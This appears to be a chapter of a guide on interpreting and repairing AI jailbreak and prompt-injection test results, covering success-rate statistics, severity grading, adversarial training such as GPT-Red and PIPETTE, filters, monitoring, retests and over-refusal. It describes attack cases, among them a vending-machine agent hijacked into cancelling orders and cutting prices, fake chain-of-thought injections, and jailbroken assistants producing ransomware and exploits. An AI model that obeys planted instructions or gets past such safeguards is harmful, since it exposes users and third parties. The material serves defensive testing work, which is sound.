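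An attack that works once and then fails when repeated is hard to dismiss. Even if it fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, and many attackers would be willing to try ten or twenty times.

Next, staff read a sample of the reported successes, because automated judges make mistakes. In this example they read 100, chosen at random, and find that 70 are real:

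400 × 0.70 = 280 real successes, or 28% of the 1,000 goals

With a sample of this size, the true figure could be from about 24% to 31%. Staff also read 100 of the 600 recorded failures and find no missed successes. By the rule of three, the judge could still have missed successes in up to 3% of the 600, or 18 goals.

Some real successes matter less than others because the provider was refusing those requests only out of caution. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic doesn't consider these requests very concerning, but its classifiers still block many of them to leave a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests get through. An attack that gets one of these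 blocked requests past the classifier gains little. A provider with a similar margin should count these successes separately.

A random sample is a good way to estimate the rate but a poor way to find the worst cases. If two of the 400 reported successes are severe, the chance that a random 100 will include neither is:

(300 ÷ 400) × (299 ÷ 399) = 0.56

Staff should therefore also read every reported success on the goals that could do the most harm, however many there are.

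### Do customers use what the tester tested?

The tester in this example had switched off the product's filters. The provider runs the suite again with them on, and this time staff read every reported success. They confirm 50, or 5% of the goals, and 48 of these are minor. In one of the other two, the assistant wrote working ransomware. In the other, it wrote working code that exploits a previously unknown flaw in widely used mail server software.

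Nearly all customers have the filters, but whether that justifies discarding the 28% depends on who the attacker is. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, so the settings that most users have determine how many are exposed. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and can choose the weakest version on sale. If 1% of customers can get the model without filters, the result without filters still matters, because someone who wants to misuse the model will try to become one of them.

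### Which part failed?

When a coding assistant helps someone break into a server, several things have usually gone wrong. The model complied with the request, and the filter didn't flag the request or the reply. The tool permissions may have let the assistant connect to outside systems. The deployer's instructions may also have contributed, for instance by stating that every user is an authorised security tester.

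To separate these causes, the provider can rerun the successful attacks, changing one part of the system at a time. It can turn the filter on and off, remove the permission to connect to other machines, or replace the deployer's instructions with neutral ones. If the attacks stop working with neutral instructions, the provider should warn that deployer before retraining the model for everyone.

In the example, turning on the filter reduced the number of successful attacks from about 280 to 50, a drop of about 82%. That is a good result, but nobody wrote those attacks to get past this filter, and an attacker who studied it would probably do better.

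The provider needs to log where each refusal came from. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, and it distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. A provider that sees only a combined refusal rate could spend months retraining a model when the problem was the API's filter.

Some providers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) calls "capability limitation". If a provider relies on this measure and a jailbroken model still gives expert answers, the measure has failed too, and training the model to refuse more often won't fix it.

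The pattern of scores can suggest where to look first.

| Pattern | Likely reading | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak only over several turns, like some models in Cisco's test | The safeguards judge each message alone and miss a gradual build-up | Send the final request by itself |
| Weak only without filters | The filters do most of the work | Try attacks written to get past the filters |
| Equally weak with and without filters | The filters don't cover this kind of attack, or weren't running | Look at the filter logs |
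| Weak on one category | Training missed the category, or its requests are mild | Read the requests |
| Weak even on plain requests, with a small Resilience Gap in MLCommons' sense | The model never learned to refuse these requests, so the attacks add little | Compare the requests with the provider's own rules |
| Strong against jailbreaks, weak against planted instructions | The model recognises harmful content but loses track of whose instructions to follow | Plant a harmless instruction, such as the verse about ducks |
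| Strong against every attack, poor on harmless requests | Over-refusal | Put harmless requests in the same disguises |

Small categories can produce false patterns. If the 1,000 goals fall into 20 categories of 50 and the model is equally weak in all of them, chance alone will spread most category rates between about 16% and 40%. A rate of 38% in one category may therefore be due to chance, so the provider should test that category with new goals before treating it as a special weakness.

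### Is it worse than before, or worse than others?

To interpret the rate, the provider needs to compare it with other models' results on the same suite. Results for its previous version are the easiest to get. In the example, the old model fails on 31% of the goals without filters and the new one on 28%, so the new model is no worse and perhaps slightly better.

On the two severe goals, however, the old model had also agreed to help. Its ransomware and exploit didn't work, so the judge recorded two failed attacks. The new model refuses at least as often, but it is better at programming, so two safeguard failures that used to be harmless are now dangerous. A provider that looked only at the two totals would have concluded that nothing had changed.

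Another reason to rerun attacks that worked on earlier models is that a repeat success points to a weakness in the provider's process for handling known attacks. The public jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had worked on the model's predecessor and still worked without modification, so the provider could have found the problem before release.

A provider may not have to run any tests to compare itself with rivals. Gray Swan has run the same private test of safeguards against chemical misuse on 54 models. In the example, the tester's results for two rivals' public services are 3% and 9%, so the provider's 5% with filters is about average.

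An average score is only weak evidence that a model is secure, because the whole industry may share a weakness. FAR.AI instead proposes a minimum standard, which according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* consists entirely of defences that other developers already run in production. A provider that falls below it will therefore find it hard to argue that the defences are impractical. But a standard built from current practice can't require more than the best current practice, which may not be enough against some attacks.

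### How severe is it?

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a class of security problem will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so they can set priorities. Ordinary software has had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10, for about two decades.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a similar rating for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating depends on how much capability the attacker gains, how wide the jailbreak's scope is and how easy it is to deploy.

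Anthropic had already published an early draft of a scale with closely related criteria. Resilient Cyber names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners on the draft. The scale grades jailbreaks for hacking on five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Two of the invented provider's 50 remaining successes illustrate the scale. One is a role-play prompt from a public forum that works nine times in ten. Its result is trivial, because it gets the assistant to list a company's publicly reachable services, which free scanners also do. The other is the mail server exploit, which is severe but works once in 50 tries. The tester spent three months developing the technique and has kept it confidential.

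| Axis | What it measures | Role-play prompt | Mail server exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets it works on | not scored | 0, if it works on only this flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attack takes once someone knows the technique | not scored | low |
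| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | not scored | 0 |

The role-play prompt gets CJS-0 because its capability gain is zero. Scoring stops at that point, so it doesn't matter that the prompt is public and nearly always works.

The provider adds up the exploit's scores on the four axes to get a provisional level. The zeros for breadth and discoverability lower this level, but it is only a minimum, and the provider may raise it if the rubric underestimates the real risk. One reason Anthropic lists for raising it is an output that is severe enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The provider could easily defend a final grade of CJS-3 or CJS-4. If the provider had compared only success rates, the role-play prompt would have looked 45 times worse than the exploit.

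The low success rate could affect the grade if an attacker needed an expert to pick out the one good answer in 50. The capability gain would then be lower, because the attacker would still be supplying the expertise. This hardly applies to exploits, since an attacker can test whether an exploit works.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software. A jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is sensible, but it means that grades become outdated. It also means that the more help attackers can get from other companies' models, the less severe each provider's own jailbreaks are rated. Each provider could then truthfully say that its model adds little,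 even though together they have made the help easy to get.

The scale is also unsuitable for prompt injection. A planted instruction that makes the mail assistant forward private messages harms the user, but it would probably score zero because it gives the attacker no new hacking ability. For these attacks a provider needs other criteria, such as what the attacker obtains, whether the user can undo the damage and how many users are exposed.

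Providers and outsiders often disagree about how severe a weakness is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but contest the severity and decide alone when to fix the problems. They also say that one alleged jailbreak in a narrow area of hacking led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic later made available again. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, wants the US government to collect reports of new jailbreaks, assess their severity and match the response to it. An outside assessor would remove the provider's incentive to grade its own model leniently, but would need access to evidence that the provider may prefer to keep private.

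### Does the rate matter if one reliable attack is enough?

FAR.AI ranks models by the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak, because an attacker can keep reusing one attack that works. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, similarly distinguishes a single bad reply from a universal jailbreak, a method that works consistently enough to get someone through a harmful project that takes many exchanges with the model.

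Suppose such a project needs ten answers, and the attacker can repeat each question until he gets one. He then needs about 11 requests on average with an attack that works 95% of the time and 25 with one that works 40% of the time, so the lower success rate hardly hinders him. The success rate matters much more if he can ask each question only once. His chance of getting all ten answers is then 0.95^10, or 60%, with the first attack and about 0.01% with the second.

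The two attacks differ in how many failed attempts they produce, on average 15 for the less reliable one and fewer than one for the other. If the provider monitors failed attempts and closes suspicious accounts, 15 failures may well be enough to stop the attacker. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on his own computer, nobody else sees the failures. A lower success rate for a given attack therefore protects mainly against misuse that somebody is monitoring.

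For some harms, though, the rate is what matters. Suppose a stranger sends the same planted instruction to 100,000 users of the mail assistant. If it works 5% of the time with one model and 0.5% of the time with another, 5,000 people lose private mail in the first case and 500 in the second. The attack works against both models, but it does a tenth as much damage with the second.

The meaning of a low score depends on the threat model. If small harms add up over many users, a provider should look at how often the likely attacks succeed. It should instead ask whether a reliable attack exists, and how hard it would be to find, if a single success could be disastrous. An average over a whole attack suite is a rough substitute for either of these measures.

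### Should the score be for the model or the product?

The argument for scoring the product is that customers never use the model on its own. A provider that invests in good filters instead of more refusal training may protect its users just as well, but a test of the model alone would not measure the filters' effect.

The case for scoring the model is that the other safeguards can fail or be missing. A deployer may switch them off, a cloud platform may offer the model without them, and downloaded weights come without the provider's filters.

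This disagreement is partly about the purpose of the test. The Frontier Model Forum notes in a 2024 brief on biological risk that testers run many evaluations of dangerous ability after a model's later training but before anyone adds mitigations. These evaluations show what is at stake if the safeguards fail. The Forum's "safeguard evaluations" measure the harmful help that remains after the guardrails are in place.

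*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI in 2025, argues that companies must report results from both before and after mitigations. To illustrate, it applies risk thresholds of 60% accuracy for ability and 20% compliance with harmful requests to four older models. The paper acknowledges that these thresholds are arbitrary. Using two makes sense, though, because a model that complies with half of all harmful requests may do little damage if its answers are wrong, while a very capable model may be dangerous even if it complies with only 5% of them.

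Even two results may be too few. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once per model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. The paper starts from the lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

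Its seven recommendations include shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which safeguards block harmless prompts. Developers would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass. They would specify how the requirements tighten as the model offers more help with biological misuse, and reassess the safeguards when someone finds a new weakness. Vetted scientists would get access to more of the model's abilities, with extra oversight.

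GovAI observes that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model and omit others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine all of these and indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. These levels would suit the invented provider better than a single score, since its product might be safe enough against a curious teenager but not against an organised criminal group. A combined level could still hide a weak safeguard behind strong ones, unless the weakest safeguard limited the level. GovAI's framework is preliminary and covers only biological misuse, so a provider would have to adapt it for hacking or prompt injection.

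For the invented provider, the 5% is the better guide to what customers face now. The 28% shows how much the protection depends on the filter, and it would be the more relevant figure if the provider released the weights. The dispute makes no difference for the two severe goals, because the attacks worked with and without the filter.

### Accept, limit, repair or hold back?

The decision depends on those two goals. If the provider fixed the 48 minor successes and left the severe ones, its attack success rate would fall from 5% to 0.2%, but an attacker could still get ransomware. If it fixed only the severe ones, the rate would fall only to 4.8%, but the worst known problems would be gone.

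Published safety policies take a similar approach, tying new safeguards to what a model could help someone do rather than to its average score on an attack suite. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers whose policies set capability thresholds at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new mitigations. For hacking, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes extra safeguards for a model that has crossed a threshold and could enable serious harm without them.

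The provider can accept most of the 48 minor successes, as long as it tells deployers about them. An insult that hardly matters in a tool for professional programmers may be unacceptable in one for schools, and the deployer can judge that better than the provider.

Limiting the product would help with some failures but not these two. Removing the assistant's permission to connect to other machines would stop it from attacking a server itself, but the user could copy the exploit and run it elsewhere. The provider would have to restrict the assistant's ability to write exploits. Anthropic takes this approach with Fable 5, where it expects to block exploit development and other high-risk dual-use work until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust. As a result, legitimate security staff lose a useful tool.

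If a restriction or a repair stops the two severe attacks and close variants of them, the provider can release the product. Otherwise it should hold the release back. The case for waiting is stronger with open weights, because the provider can't recall them if the repair proves inadequate.

The provider should also find out how many more such failures there are. Suppose only 20 of the suite's 1,000 goals were severe. Two successful attacks in 20 is a rate of 10%, twice the overall figure, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 30%. The suite was large enough to measure the average quite precisely, but it had too few severe goals to show how often the product fails on them. Adding 100 severe goals would therefore be more useful than adding 1,000 ordinary ones.

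## How to repair a weakness and test again

The provider of the hypothetical coding assistant now has to stop the two attacks that produced working ransomware and a working mail server exploit. It can block those attacks directly, retrain the model, add filters, restrict what the assistant may do, or watch for suspicious accounts. These measures take from hours to months. Each leaves gaps, so a provider will usually need several.

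### Blocking a known attack

The fastest repair is a rule or filter that recognises the reported attack. It protects against people who copy the prompt, which matters a lot when the prompt is already on a public forum, but does little against someone who understands why the prompt worked and can reword it. The provider should also add the attack to its own test collection. Otherwise it may release a new model that is still vulnerable to an old public jailbreak, as DeepSeek did in the case that Struppek and colleagues reported.

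In August 2025, the AI security company SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 in three configurations. According to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025), attacks succeeded 89% of the time with no system prompt, 43% with a basic one and 45% with a "hardened" one. The claim that the failure rate fell from 89% to under 1% within two weeks of patching has no clear source, and neither SPLX nor OpenAI seems to have published a retest with that result. OpenAI told SC Media only that it was continually improving its safeguards.

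Adding a system prompt, with no change to the model, produced the large fall in the published figures, from 89% to 43%. The two-point difference between the basic and hardened prompts could easily be chance. SC Media also gives a score for security alone, 43.4% with the basic prompt. Higher is better on that scale, so more than half of the security attacks probably still worked. The set-up may also partly explain why Microsoft's red team reached the opposite verdict. CyberScoop quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that GPT-5 ranked among OpenAI's safest models in the team's tests.

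If a failure rate really did fall from 89% to under 1% in two weeks, it would show that the provider had stopped those particular attacks. A filter that matched their wording or a new default system prompt could do that. Testing again with reworded attacks helps show whether the repair also covers the techniques behind them. If 8 of the 1,000 original attacks still work after the patch but 300 of 1,000 reworded ones do, the repair depends mostly on wording, and an attacker can get round it in an afternoon. If only about 10 of the reworded attacks work, the repair probably covers the techniques.

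### Training on attacks: GPT-Red

Training changes the model itself, so the protection applies in every product that uses the model, including those without filters. The provider collects successful attacks and trains the model to respond to them properly. For a jailbreak, that usually means refusing. For an indirect prompt injection, the model has to ignore the planted instruction and finish the task rather than refuse, because the user's request is legitimate.

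OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the largest published effort of this kind. During training, the attacking model, GPT-Red, was rewarded for causing valid failures, such as successful prompt injections. The defender models trained at the same time and were rewarded for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as part of a web page, an email or a file, and what counted as success. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

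On OpenAI's hardest direct injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate a model's own reasoning. These succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

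This is strong evidence that the training worked against attacks like GPT-Red's, but weaker evidence about other attackers. OpenAI measured the 0.05% failure rate in scenarios it had kept out of training, but GPT-Red generated the attacks for both training and testing. Outside testers who used other attacks and tasks found much higher failure rates for the same model. The sixfold improvement is also hard to interpret without the two failure rates it compares.

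GPT-Red seems to be a capable attacker outside its training scenarios. In a replica of the competition that OpenAI attributes to Dziemian and colleagues, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The main obstacle to copying the method is the amount of computing it requires. OpenAI used about as much on GPT-Red as on some of its largest later-stage training runs. The method also produces a dangerous model, which OpenAI keeps for internal use.

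### When thousands of attacks are really a few

Retraining a model on more successful attacks doesn't always make it more resistant. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that agents retrained on a larger set of attacks were easier to hijack, based on a study by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *PIPETTE*.

They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained the models on each attacker's successful attacks, either by having the model imitate correct actions or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and earns a reward for finishing them without following the planted instruction. They tested each retrained model with three new attacks on 40 different tasks and reported the result for the most successful attack. The last column shows results for PIPETTE's attacker, which they designed after seeing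 the first results.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks collected on Qwen3 4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning: tasks hijacked | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation: tasks hijacked | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning: tasks hijacked | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation: tasks hijacked | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

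PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differed by only one or two tasks. The finding depends mainly on the third, 19 tasks against 11, and even there the 95% intervals overlap (about 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%). Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen model on all 40 tasks, so both retrained versions were probably still better than the original.

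The explanation is more convincing than the headline claim. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by repeating it. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have checks that encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its checks by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He et al. had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, then sorted the descriptions into techniques. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's techniques soon stopped accounting for more of the unseen attacks as its collection grew, and growth in PISmith's collection brought no improvement.

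PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for a successful attack that its known techniques don't explain. It collected the most attacks, and they gave the best defence in all four comparisons, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The attackers also differed in other ways, including how they sampled, so variety may not account for the whole improvement.

GPT-Red may avoid some of this problem. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a model that stayed the same, so a technique that worked once kept working. GPT-Red's defenders learned as it trained, which should have made old techniques less rewarding. OpenAI says this forced GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, but the results it gives are success rates, which don't measure diversity. A provider using either approach should count distinct techniques as well as successful attacks. If 7,000 successful attacks use only a dozen techniques,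 the next step is to look for other techniques.

Training can also make a model less useful. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and 15% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, perhaps because it had learned to stop whenever something in the data looked like an instruction. PIPETTE's own training method avoids most of this loss. It teaches the agent to check whether the material it has just read contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. After this training, Llama completed 41% of ordinary tasks, and a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, completed 93%, compared with 94% before.

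### Filters on input and output

A filter is a separate program or model that reads the main model's input, output, or both. The provider can update it without retraining anything, and it can catch a harmful reply after the model fails to refuse. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can read common encodings and text in images, and that consider the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages. They also warn that obfuscation and indirect phrasing often get past filters that read only text.

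For that reason they suggest monitoring the model's reasoning and its activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply). If an attacker gets the model to encode its answer, a filter may be unable to read the output, but the reasoning before it may be in plain language. Activation monitors can be harder to fool because they draw on the model's internal representation of what it is writing. Only the provider or someone with the weights has the access both methods need, and activation monitors also need careful calibration.

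The main drawback of a filter is false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Engineers quoted by Security Boulevard point out that filters also slow responses and increase computing bills.

For agents, repair has another drawback that ordinary tests can miss. He et al. compared several defences for Qwen3 4B against five kinds of fixed prompt injection.

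| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside material | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL (isolation) | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

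The two filters appear to have no drawback in the last column, but under attack they discard the whole document that contains the planted instruction, including the parts the user needs. An attacker could therefore stop the mail assistant from reading an invoice just by adding an obvious injection to it. Repeating the user's request is much weaker protection, but it adds very little overhead and even helped the agent finish its work.

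### Limits on what an agent may read and do

Limits on what the model can do reduce the damage when it fails. The mail assistant could draft replies for the user to send, or send mail only to people already in the address book. These limits work whatever wording the attacker uses, as long as ordinary software enforces them and the model can't override them.

OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation and then attack a real AI agent, made by the company Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cancel another customer's order, to order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. The system enforced its minimum price of $0.50, but that minimum was far too low. Requiring human approval for any price cut of more than 20% would have stopped two of the three attacks without making the model any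 more resistant.

CaMeL, the isolation method in the table, goes further by using two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other, which can't use any tools, reads the outside material. A planted instruction can't add a new action to the fixed plan. But some legitimate tasks depend on what the agent reads, such as "do whatever the client asks for in her last email". The agent can't plan those in advance, and in the comparison CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an agent with no defence.

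Limiting the coding assistant's tools can't stop its two severe failures, so the provider has to rely more on training, filters and monitoring.

### Monitoring and closing accounts

The provider can monitor for suspicious behaviour across many conversations, such as a user who rewords the same refused request 30 times, and then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. This limits how often someone can try an attack, but it doesn't make any single attempt less likely to work.

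Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and that the provider detects one failed attempt in five and closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before he loses the account is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.048

With one account, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding before it is closed, whereas with unlimited attempts he would almost certainly succeed eventually. If he can open ten accounts, his chance rises to 1 − 0.952^10, or 39%. Account closures are therefore much more effective when new accounts are hard to get, for instance because the provider checks identities before it offers its most capable models.

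Monitoring also costs money, and it reduces users' privacy because the provider has to keep conversations long enough to examine them. The provider will sometimes block security staff whose work looks like an attack. It may also notice a successful attack only after the user has the ransomware.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues published FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards with their leaderboard. Under this standard, a model should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent anyone from reliably using the listed jailbreak techniques, or easily found combinations, to get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

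Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. A model that fails is open to attacks that other companies' models already resist, while one that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which version 1.0 leaves out. It may also have a jailbreak that falls just short of the leaderboard's 75% cut-off but is reliable enough for some attackers.

Timm and colleagues recommend the filters and monitors already described, and training the model to prioritise the system prompt over the user's instructions. They also advise providers to turn every jailbreak they discover into a template for future tests. They describe these measures as their best understanding of how to reach the standard at low cost. That may be optimistic, because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. FAR.AI also didn't test the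 defences one at a time, so a provider can't tell from the results which to build first.

Google and xAI, whose models were vulnerable to the universal jailbreaks, received an unredacted report before publication. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied publicly that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

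Shah has a point, since FAR.AI didn't check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But all the goals concerned weapons or hacking, and outside experts had reviewed half of them for harmfulness. His reply is a reason to grade each jailbreak by severity, but it doesn't explain why two other companies' models resisted all the jailbreaks.

### Measuring over-refusal

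The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, gives providers less reason to make their models refuse everything. It combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which uses common attack techniques. The models get both harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kind of harm. For hacking, a harmless request might be for help restoring files after a ransomware attack.

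The index then combines the share of harmful requests the model refused with the share of harmless ones it answered, and gives refusals more weight. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. With equal weights, B wins easily:

- Model A: 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 60 = 79.5
- Model B: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 95 = 92.5

If refusals counted for 80% of the score, A would score higher, 91.2 to 91.0, despite turning away 40% of honest users. These weights are invented, but any combined score can hide a weakness like this. A provider should compare both rates with those of its previous model before it looks at the total.

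The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes it easier to agree on which requests a model should refuse, but it leaves out many of the borderline cases where over-refusal is most likely. A good result on the index wouldn't show that the coding assistant still helps a security team test its own network. To check that, the provider needs to test the assistant on harmless requests from its actual customers. For an agent, the provider also needs to measure how many tasks the agent completes while under attack.

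### Designing the retest

The provider should set aside some attacks before it begins the repair. It should hold back whole techniques and, if possible, whole types of task, because a random split would leave reworded copies of the same attack on both sides. A study by He and colleagues trained models on one benchmark and tested them on two others with different tasks and attacks. It also excluded from the test some simple attacks used to prepare the models.

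For the coding assistant, the retest could consist of these parts.

| Part | What it helps the provider find out |
|---|---|
| The original attacks | Whether the reported failures have stopped |
| The same techniques in new words | Whether the repair depends on wording |
| Techniques held back from training | Whether the repair extends to other attacks |
| An adaptive attacker | How well the model withstands someone who keeps trying |
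| Harmless requests, some in the same disguises | Whether the model now refuses too much |

Testing with an attacker that adapts often changes the result. SecOPD, an earlier training method, cut the success rate of fixed prompt injections to nearly zero. But when He and colleagues let an attacker revise its injections up to 248 times per task, the attacker succeeded on 30% of the 40 difficult tasks against Qwen3.6 27B trained with SecOPD. With PIPETTE, the same attacker succeeded on 5% of the tasks against Qwen3.6 27B. Against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE reduced the rate from 92.5% to 10%. A stronger attacker might succeed more often, because these attacks were written by a small model with 4 billion parameters and no instructions for beating PIPETTE in particular.

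The retest should allow the same number of attempts per attack as the first test. An attack with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If the first test allowed ten attempts and the retest allows one, the measured success rate will fall from about 40% to 5% even if the weakness hasn't been repaired.

The tests before and after a repair also need the same judge. People should check a sample of its decisions on each version, because a repair can change how the model declines. GPT-5, for example, introduced "safe completions", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can instead of refusing outright. A judge that looks for refusal phrases could count these replies as successful attacks. Timm and colleagues avoided this by checking replies against a list of specific harmful information and ignoring any harmless information.

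It's best to run the old and new versions on the same goals, so the provider can look at just the goals whose results changed. Suppose the old version fails on 10 of 100 new severe goals and the repaired one fails on 3. Treated as separate results, these failure rates have overlapping intervals (about 5% to 17% and 1% to 9%). But suppose eight goals went from failing to safe and one went from safe to failing. A repair with no effect would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The provider should also find out why the one goal got worse.

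Later models need the same retest, because improvements can disappear. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says its reports prompted fixes in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, including for problems found by testing whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas. Its later *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that Gemini 3 Pro had lost the improvement and hardly ever refused such requests, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time. The test used plain requests with no jailbreak, but repairs against attacks can be lost in the same way.

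Cisco suggests that organisations publish success rates by attack family for every release, and hold back deployment if a model has got worse on the three most important attack procedures or types of content. Gray Swan runs its private benchmarks on each new release. A provider can do the same with the attacks it kept out of training, but should retire any it later trains on.

### After an open-weight release

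An open-weight provider can publish a repaired version but can't recall the old one, so the repair only helps if users choose to install it. A company that runs a mail assistant has a good reason to install a repair that protects against planted instructions. Someone who uses the model to write ransomware will keep the old version if the repair blocks that use.

Repairs after release can still help a lot against prompt injection. He and colleagues hardened four open-weight models that other organisations had already released, so a deployer with enough skill and computing power doesn't have to wait for the provider. The provider can make this easier by publishing the repaired weights and a recommended filter, and, once the main deployers have had time to upgrade, the attacks that the old version fails to resist. It can also ask hosting companies to replace the old version, which would protect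 customers who never chose a version themselves.

The options against misuse are much weaker. Hosting companies can add filters and close accounts, which at least stops people who lack the hardware to run the model themselves. The provider can remove the old weights from its own page, although copies will remain elsewhere. It can also warn the people most likely to suffer from the attack. If the model can write a working exploit for a mail server, the server's makers need to know so they can fix the flaw and protect anyone who installs the update.

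## What the law asks of a provider with a weak result

A low resilience score does not by itself breach the EU's AI Act, because the Act sets no minimum score. A provider can still break the law by never running the tests, failing to act on the results, or giving the authorities a false account of them. The duties differ between high-risk systems, the most capable general-purpose models and everything else. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act covers companies that put their models on the EU market wherever they are based, including American and Chinese ones.

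### Article 15: high-risk systems

A system is high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or a medical device. The mail assistant wouldn't normally qualify, but a version that ranked job applications probably would.

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. An applicant who hides an instruction in his CV fits this description. A jailbreak by the recruiter is a harder case, because he is authorised to use the system. However, the article also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, without limiting who writes them, so a provider shouldn't assume it excludes the recruiter's attacks.

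The law requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, with technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Under another article, the system's intended purpose and the state of the art also matter. An attack success rate of 10% could therefore be acceptable in one product and break the law in another, and an acceptable rate could become unacceptable once competitors had found a better defence.

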